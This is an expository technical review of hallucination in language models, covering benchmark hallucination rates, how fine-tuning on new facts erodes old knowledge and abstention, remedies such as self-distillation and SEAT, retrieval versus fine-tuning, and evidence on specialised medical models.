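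Hallucination rates on the current version differ widely. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra from its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
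| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Fable's figure follows from its other scores. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 means that it answered another 12% wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly. Fable still has the best net score because it answers so many questions correctly that few remain for it to get wrong.

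Argon must have given far fewer wrong answers. Its rate of 4% means that it got at most about 4 in every 100 questions wrong, and probably closer to 2. But its net score was no higher than 64, so it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. If it got 60% right and 1.6% wrong, it would be a better choice than Fable only if a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

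A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model or much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion weights, came third on this measure, probably by abstaining on most of the test.

Large models can also become more cautious without losing accuracy. In September, using its old set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was also four percentage points higher, so it gave at least 44% fewer wrong answers. By contrast, many of the small models trained to abstain gave fewer correct answers afterwards. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new set of questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have since become more prone to hallucinate.

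### Longer conversations and the effect of search

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested three-turn conversations about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Models were told to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or didn't support the claim. For programming, it counted responses that invented a package, an import or a function call.

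The models tested date from 2025. The table gives hallucination rates as a share of checkable claims, or of responses for programming.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
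| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These rates are much higher than the ones OpenAI reports for ordinary conversations, partly because the questions are harder and the rule is stricter, since a true claim with the wrong citation counts against the model. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of only around 1% on LongFact, one of OpenAI's two public sets of long-answer questions, even without web access. A model can therefore be very reliable on well-documented topics and still fail often when it has to give exact details from a guideline or a paper.

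Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. For comparison, moving from GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered the rate from 64.8% to 53.8%. But search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse on programming.

Search also eliminated a larger share of wrong references than of unsupported claims. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share not supported by their sources from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human reviewers 87.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% for two people working independently.

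The models hallucinated more in later turns, except in programming, an increase that a test with single questions would not measure. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, probably because the model treats its earlier answer as evidence.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, including some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's response depends on whether a name is familiar. The training data may include enough about an obscure paper to make it seem familiar, but not enough for the model to recall the paper's findings.

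### Why outsiders can't trace the gains to a training method

OpenAI's system cards for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra describe in almost the same words how the models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. That description can't explain why o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor while the other two hallucinated less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on disclosure, gives the company zero for explaining how it acquired its training data.

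The GPT-5 system card is more informative than most. In it, OpenAI reports that it rewarded the model for admitting that a task is impossible, and that it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. But OpenAI doesn't report how much weight either reward had, how each helped or hurt the model, or how it rewarded factual answers.

Comparisons between released models also combine the effects of several changes. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Better pre-training could have given the model more facts or a better sense of which facts it knows, while a penalty for wrong answers could have made it abstain more often. Either change might contribute to a fall from 92% to 51%.

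On HalluHard, the average hallucination rate falls from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. The effect of size is hard to isolate, because the three models may also differ in training.

Some models can run with or without reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison, but the effect of reasoning varies. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level tested. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high, presumably with the same weights. So part of the difference between two published scores may come from the reasoning setting rather than from training.

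A single model name can cover more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update, distinguishes the new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT from the July version that remained in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The reported 68% reduction applies to the ChatGPT version, but Artificial Analysis may have measured the 92% rate on the July version.

Some comparisons still suggest that training contributed to the fall in hallucination. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, although they answered nearly the same share of questions correctly (22% and 24%). Greater knowledge can't explain that difference, so OpenAI probably changed how it trained the model to respond when unsure. The scores don't show whether it used example answers, human preferences or a penalty for errors.

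To separate these causes, a developer would have to test the same model before and after each stage of training, using the same questions and effort setting. OpenAI published results by stage for InstructGPT in 2022, so outsiders can distinguish the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF for that model.

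## What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Domain fine-tuning is usually meant to teach the model both a task, such as answering a pharmacist's question in one line, and facts that the original model lacks. Learning the task mostly changes how the model uses the knowledge it already has, while learning facts adds to that knowledge. Ordinary domain data teaches both at once. For example, training on a question about a new drug's maximum dose, with the number as the answer, shows the model what kind of answer to write and also pushes it to memorise that number.

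Learning new facts in fine-tuning can make a model give wrong answers about facts it used to know, but learning only the task does much less damage.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and a set of short questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. They first asked the model every question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

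- **Highly known** (24%): the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known** (23%): it was right with some prompts but not others.
- **Weakly known** (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown** (36%): all 170 answers were wrong. Asked where Benedict is, for instance, the model suggested Louisiana and New Mexico, but the answer was Hubbard County.

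The team built equal-sized training sets in which the share of facts unknown to the model ranged from none to all. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data), by which time it had memorised every training answer. The test questions covered different facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training. It never abstained, so every wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

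The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. A simple equation described the pattern well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half of the training set consists of unknown examples, learning all of those examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

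Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on seven kinds of question not in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar towns are could therefore make the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer even when it lacked the knowledge, as one would expect from Schulman's argument about imitation.

### What early stopping and filtering achieve

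Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, removing the examples with facts the model didn't know barely changed the results. After 50 epochs, removing them made a large difference. Filtering out unknown facts is therefore safer when a developer can't find one good stopping point, for example because the data mixes many tasks and accuracy peaks at a different time on each.

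Training on the examples the model knew best did not produce the best results. The table shows the results of training on one category at a time.

| Training examples | Test accuracy with early stopping | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known test questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
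| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on facts that the model sometimes recalled seems to have made its recall of similar facts more reliable. After 50 epochs of training on only unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known test questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly with every prompt before training.

Filtering the training facts doesn't prevent every loss of knowledge. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B only on maybe-known facts. About 2,500 of its 72,000 unknown facts became at least sometimes answerable, but about 7,100 of its 34,000 highly known facts dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes were random, because the categories depend on sampled answers, but retesting the model without fine-tuning suggested that training caused many of them.

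Discarding unfamiliar examples may also waste useful data. In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) sorted medical exam questions into four equal groups by how often the model answered them correctly. They multiplied the training loss by 0.1 for the group with the most errors and by 0.5 for the next. In all four models they tested, average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points higher than when they discarded the worst group.

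Another option is to keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the training set in which half the questions were unknown. After 50 epochs, the model trained on the original answers got 38.8% of test questions right and 61.2% wrong. The model trained on the changed answers got 34.4% right and 21.2% wrong, and abstained on 44.4%. The change reduced wrong answers by about two-thirds and lowered the share of correct answers by 4.4 percentage points.

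All of these methods limit how many new facts the model learns, so they suit a developer who wants to teach a task but not one who wants to add facts.

### Learning new facts and keeping the old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model new facts without encouraging hallucination. They treat the problem as factual forgetting, in which later training makes a model lose facts it used to answer correctly. Their main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts held out of training.

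In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the team removed the unknown facts from the training data, there was no such drop, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause.

Their remedy is self-distillation, which trains the model while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. It has three steps:

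1. Train the model on the known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model as the "teacher".
3. Continue training the model, now the "student", on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions.

The loss in the last step is

loss = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = average of τ² × KL(softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ))

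L_task is the usual loss for predicting the next word, and it trains the student to give the new answer. L_distill is a KL penalty, averaged over the positions in the training text. As in RLHF, it keeps the student close to a frozen copy, which discourages the student from changing its other predictions more than necessary. The scores that each model gives to every possible next token are written as z, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The team set the penalty's weight, λ, to 1 and the temperature, τ, to 0.5.

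With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. The model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of about 100 facts out of 8,000.

| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |
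| All weights, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

LoRA, which many domain projects use, reduced forgetting but protected old facts much less than self-distillation did.

The last two rows come from selective freezing, which trains only some of a model's layers. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and probably store many of its facts. Training only the attention layers preserved old facts and taught the task, since the model correctly answered 94.6% of the known training questions, but it learned almost none of the new facts.

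This way of freezing worked less well in the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, so the team had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix. They conclude that forgetting depends on how much new information the model stores, whichever layers store it. Self-distillation worked in both models, ending 2–3 points below training without unknown facts, compared with 11–12 points below for ordinary fine-tuning.

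Models were more likely to forget facts they knew less firmly. In the 1.5B model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on maybe-known facts from about 64% to 43%, while self-distillation kept it at about 58%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some forgotten facts may still be in the weights but have become harder to recall.

An experiment in which unknown facts make up half the training data overstates the problem for many ordinary projects. The team therefore also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on 229 known facts was 82.0% before training, rose to 86.9% and ended at 79.5%, a net loss of about six questions. With self-distillation it ended at 85.2%, and with attention-only training at 86.0%. An AI judge rated the self-distilled model's responses about as highly as those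 of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the attention-only model's slightly lower. Self-distillation didn't require sorting the data into known and unknown facts in this test, which makes it easier to use in practice.

### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first is imitation, in which training on new facts teaches the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. The second is capacity, in which new facts displace old ones because the model has limited room to store them. The third is interference, in which the model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one name also changes its answer for others.

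To separate these causes, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the question format and the countries were the same, and the model learned all the new facts. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With up to a million random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points.

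They then replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The closer the resemblance, the more the model forgot:

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
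|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results suggest that interference is the main cause of forgetting. Limited capacity can't easily explain them, because a million facts should need similar room whatever the places are called. Nor can imitation, since the model was learning to answer unfamiliar questions in every condition.

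These results don't rule out imitation as a cause of other hallucinations, however. Every test question concerned a fact that the model had known, while Schulman's argument is about whether a model guesses or abstains when it can't answer. A model could lose old facts through interference and also learn to guess through imitation. Random identifiers are also easy to tell apart from ordinary names, so a model that learned to guess about them might not guess about other things.

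The paper explains interference by treating the model as a memory that links each name to an answer. If the model represents the new name as a vector k_new and an old one as k_old, one training step changes the score of a possible answer for the old name by roughly

change = η × A × (k_new · k_old)

η is the learning rate, and A depends on the answers involved and is positive for the one the model is learning. The dot product k_new · k_old is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. So when the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece. After enough such steps, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy" for Milan. Self-distillation reduces this effect by limiting changes to the scores of competing answers. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, matching only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position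 cut forgetting to about 3 points, while matching 76 random tokens left it at about 10.

The theory predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared similarity. This prediction fits the results within each experiment better than across experiments. With the measured similarities, the product is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Part of the measured similarity may be common to all names and not affect recall. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative.

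### Evidence from invented biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also traced forgetting to stored associations. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. The model's attention patterns hardly changed as it forgot the original people, and a tiny network with no attention layers reproduced the main results. This suggests the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, which fits the freezing results from the 1.5B model.

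Zucchet's model, however, lost much of its old knowledge early, in the first few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new people, so early stopping would not have helped. Since the model had seen only biographies, every new person may have resembled the old ones closely enough to interfere. Mixing old biographies into the new data (replay) helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

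The same study found that the model began to hallucinate during pre-training, making confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen as soon as it started to learn facts about individuals. Fine-tuning on new people therefore had to overcome these false predictions as well as add the correct facts.

Gekhman's equation uses the total share of unknown facts, but the kind of fact also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When every training question about one attribute concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a small number of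 new facts greatly reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. Specialised data may often be like this, for instance when a company's internal product codes are all new to the model.

Dang and colleagues also found that the order of the training data matters. They trained a model first on unknown facts, then on known facts, which made up 20% of the total. This brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known facts into the rest of the data worked less well.

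They attribute the forgetting to a loss of attention to the person's name in the question, which seems to conflict with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed. Their evidence for this explanation is also mixed. When they penalised changes in the attention layers' output, accuracy on Wikipedia questions recovered substantially, but attention to the names in those questions fell further. Reduced attention may therefore be a side effect of forgetting in some cases.

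Dang's results do support the idea that surface resemblance determines where the damage spreads. Training on a reasoning task with unknown facts lowered accuracy by 26 points on the same task, by 17–19 points on tasks with similar wording, and by only 6–7 points on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. Kaplan's experiment varied the names and kept the question the same, while Dang's varied the wording of the question, so similarity in names and similarity in wording both seem to matter.

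### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Retrieval supplies new facts without changing the weights, so it can't cause this kind of forgetting. Models have also usually answered questions about new events more accurately with retrieval than after training on articles about those events.

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the two methods from Microsoft. The team wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that took place after the models' training data ended. They either gave the models relevant passages from Wikipedia or fine-tuned them on the articles. They also tried fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of each passage, because a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in another form.

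Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using over 10,000 questions about events in 2024. Each question required combining several facts. Besides training on articles, they trained models on questions with labelled answers. All the questions in the table had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

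| | Original model | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | – |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Llama2-7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | – | 81.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | – | 83.2% |

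In the earlier study, training on articles helped little and made Llama2 worse. Accuracy rose with each paraphrase that Ovadia and colleagues added, but retrieval was still far more accurate. Combining training with retrieval didn't improve on retrieval alone. With retrieval, Mistral scored 83.0% after training on paraphrases and 87.5% without any training.

The last column, which seems to favour fine-tuning, isn't a like-for-like comparison. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages about the same events. The fine-tuned models also had an extra output layer trained to choose among the options. They may have learned the events or what correct options tend to look like, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training can mix the two. Testing the models on events left out of training would help to separate them.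 Even if the models did learn the events, a company would need labelled questions about every new fact it wanted to add.

Both comparisons probably understate the risk of fine-tuning, because they measured accuracy on new events but not whether the models had forgotten older ones. The models also had to choose one of the listed answers, so the scores don't show how often the models would abstain or invent an answer when writing freely.

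Retrieval can also produce wrong answers. *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes that models don't reliably follow supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in pre-training, as happens when a familiar fact has changed. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies whose models must answer from documents outside the training data, but warns that it moves the reliability problem to the search system. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model can quote it accurately and still give a wrong answer.

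## Specialised models inside and outside their domain

Fine-tuning a model on one domain can improve its answers in that domain but make it hallucinate more on questions outside it. This is a form of over-fitting, in which the model adapts so closely to its training examples that it applies patterns from them to questions where those patterns don't hold.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general chat model on 50,000 questions and answers about common drugs. Each answer is one line long, such as a maximum dose, and none is "I don't know". A pharmacist then asks two questions that the training data doesn't cover: what dose of a drug to give for a rare metabolic disease, and whether the hospital can reclaim the sales tax on a vaccine refrigerator. Before fine-tuning, the model expressed uncertainty about the dose and answered the tax question correctly. Now it answers "20 mg a day" and "No",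 and both are wrong.

The drug question looks just like the training questions, all of which had a definite answer, so the model may be following the pattern. Its original developer had trained it to abstain when unsure, but 50,000 examples without an abstention have probably weakened that tendency. The model never learned this dose, but it had learned the tax rule and then lost it, perhaps because the new facts interfered with old ones. It should then have abstained on the tax question too, but because the tendency to abstain was weaker, it gave a false answer.

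The hospital could easily miss both errors if it tests the model on questions held back from the same 50,000, because none of those questions will be about tax or rare drugs.

### How fine-tuning weakens abstention

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of abstention directly in *SEAT*. They took two chat models that abstained appropriately on unfamiliar questions and fine-tuned each on three sets of new facts, two invented and one drawn from news stories of early 2025. They then asked questions the models could not answer, and human judges decided whether each response made this clear. The table gives the range across the three sets.

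| Training method | Llama3-8B: abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Replay (other data mixed in) | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

One question was whose death Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the models' training data ended. Llama originally replied that it knew of no such announcement. It answered "Ringo Starr's" after LoRA training on one of the invented sets, which had nothing to do with the Vatican.

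SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, keeps most of the weights fixed and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = L_facts + γ × average of KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned)

L_facts is the usual loss for learning the new facts, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers copies of the training examples in which an invented name replaces the real subject. The hospital, for instance, would replace the drug in each question with a made-up one and penalise the model for responding differently from the original model, which would usually answer "I don't know this drug". Self-distillation uses a similar penalty, but SEAT applies it to questions that resemble the training data and have no answer.

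The models trained with SEAT still learned the new facts almost perfectly. The abstention test contained only unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether the models also began to decline questions they could answer. However, the paper reports that they remained as useful on other tasks.

The reason for freezing weights is a bound on how much abstention can change:

|change in abstention| ≤ C × average distance that the final activations move

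The average is over questions the model should decline, and C is a constant. A large loss of abstention therefore requires a large shift in the activations, and training fewer weights limits that shift. However, the activations could shift a lot without affecting abstention.

How to repair a fine-tuned model depends on whether fine-tuning destroyed its internal signal that it lacks an answer or only disconnected that signal from its responses. In plots by Shen and colleagues, activations for known and invented facts formed separate groups before fine-tuning and overlapped afterwards. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), however, found that the signal survives. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each require several facts, a model admitted ignorance much less often. Simple probes could still identify from its activations which questions it should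 decline, and about 60 steps of training on abstention brought a sharp recovery.

The two results may be compatible. A plot reduces thousands of activation values to a few dimensions and can hide a difference that a probe would find. The probes also used questions with false premises, which may produce a different signal from questions about facts the model has never seen. If the signal survives, the hospital could restore much of the model's caution with a short extra round of training.

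Other kinds of fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 24% drop in abstention performance, measured on *AbstentionBench* (2025), after fine-tuning for reasoning rather than for a profession. *AbstentionBench* also found that better accuracy was associated with worse abstention on questions about events after a model's training data ended. A higher exam score therefore doesn't show that a model still declines to answer when it should.

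These tests are sensitive to prompt wording. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* found that adding an "Unknown" option can make a model abstain on problems it can solve, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning should use the same prompts.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on medicine, law or finance and then measured how often it abstained on questions outside that field. The mechanism probably doesn't depend on the subject, but the size of the loss might, especially if the professional data already includes expressions of uncertainty.

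### Gains inside the field

*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for specialisation. It used reinforcement learning to train two medical models from general ones. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. For open questions, a grading model checked the response against a list of clinical points.

HealthBench scores written responses against criteria set by physicians, and its Professional version uses tasks from clinicians' work. MedXpertQA is a multiple-choice test.

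| | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (starting model) | 31.9 | 43.6 | 28.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-9B | 68.3 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (starting model) | 33.3 | 55.5 | 40.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 71.4 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 62.5 | 57.8 | 64.4 |

Each medical model beat its starting model on every test. Both also beat GPT-6 Astra on the two HealthBench tests but scored well below it on MedXpertQA. The reward may explain part of this difference, because it followed HealthBench's scoring method and so trained the models to write responses that score well on HealthBench. None of these tests measures how often the models hallucinate or whether they abstain when they should.

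The training method addresses one cause of over-fitting. Another model supplies a sample answer to each question, but training uses that answer only while it scores higher than every answer from the model being trained. In a pilot experiment, the sample answers named a fictional product, AHA-Medicine, as the most powerful medicine of 2026. The reward was 0.5 for repeating this claim and 1 for recognising that the product was fictional. A model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning stayed at 0.5, while one trained with the new method reached 1. Imitating domain answers can thus leave a model repeating a false claim even when later training gives a higher reward for correcting it.

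A model may also sound like a specialist before it has learned much. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight Qwen models through continued pre-training on German medical text. Continued pre-training uses the same next-word prediction as ordinary pre-training, but on text from one field. An AI judge compared the models' written answers with those from before the extra training, and multiple-choice exams tested their knowledge.

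The models made 90% of their gain in the judge's scores after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and 90% of their gain on the exams after 3.5 billion. With so few models, this difference could be chance (p = 0.06), but more detailed scores support it. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement soon stopped improving, while factuality kept rising until training ended. If the hospital stopped training when its staff liked the answers, it might release a model that sounds like a clinician but has gained little knowledge.

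The gains were also uneven. On a German version of HealthBench, only two of the eight models improved. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had the best result. Its preference score against an unadapted model twice its size rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equal quality.

Training aimed at hallucination itself can help too. For *MedHallTune*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built about a million question-and-answer pairs on more than 100,000 medical images. In roughly half, the question contains something false, such as a ruptured heart wall that the image doesn't show, and the answer corrects it. Fine-tuning on this data reduced hallucination in several medical and general models and improved their answers on other medical image tests. GPT-4o wrote the training data and the hallucination test through the same process, so gains on differently worded errors might be smaller. Medical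 students and physicians did check the test questions.

Evidence from other professions is more limited. In a small experiment on a base model with 4 billion weights, the HuatuoGPT-3 method raised scores on LawBench, a set of legal tasks, from 41.8 to 67.4. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so some of that gain probably came from learning to respond in the right form. Doll and colleagues also cite Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who continued training models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. At every size, the specialised models outperformed their general counterparts for the same computing budget. However, the test measured how well the models predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about hallucination in free text.

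### Comparisons with general models

Many claims for medical models rest on comparisons with weaker or older general ones. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) instead compared each of seven medical language models with the exact model it was built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and examples, and tested each difference for statistical significance. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

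These were exam-style questions, the kind on which developers usually report gains. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) added questions about real clinical notes, which differ from the journal articles that make up much medical training data. On the clinical-note questions, the specialised models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models of each pair on the test task itself, the medical ones gained an average of 1.6% in accuracy on exam questions and showed no significant advantage on clinical notes.

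One likely reason is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same medical text. The result may not hold for newer training methods, since the models tested were built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early Mistral, and none had the kind of reinforcement learning used for HuatuoGPT-3. The studies also scored only right answers, so a medical model that tied with its original could have started guessing more or less often.

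*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for specialisation. The study put 63 open questions to seven general and three medical models, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5. The average scores below are for two pairs of models matched in size and for the highest-scoring model overall.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Safety |
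|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B (general) | 3.51 | 3.94 | 4.59 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.84 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (general) | 3.68 | 4.21 | 4.82 |
| Med42 v2-70B (medical) | 3.45 | 3.90 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 4.03 | 4.49 | 4.91 |

MedGemma did better than Gemma on all three measures, while Med42 did worse than Llama on all three. But Med42 was built on an older version of Llama, so its training may have helped, just not enough to make up for the older base. Med42 also left several questions blank, and the zeros it received for these lowered its average. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn that the models in their study differ in generation, scale of training and overall capability, so the results can't show that medical fine-tuning doesn't work. They regard pairs such as Gemma and MedGemma as better evidence.

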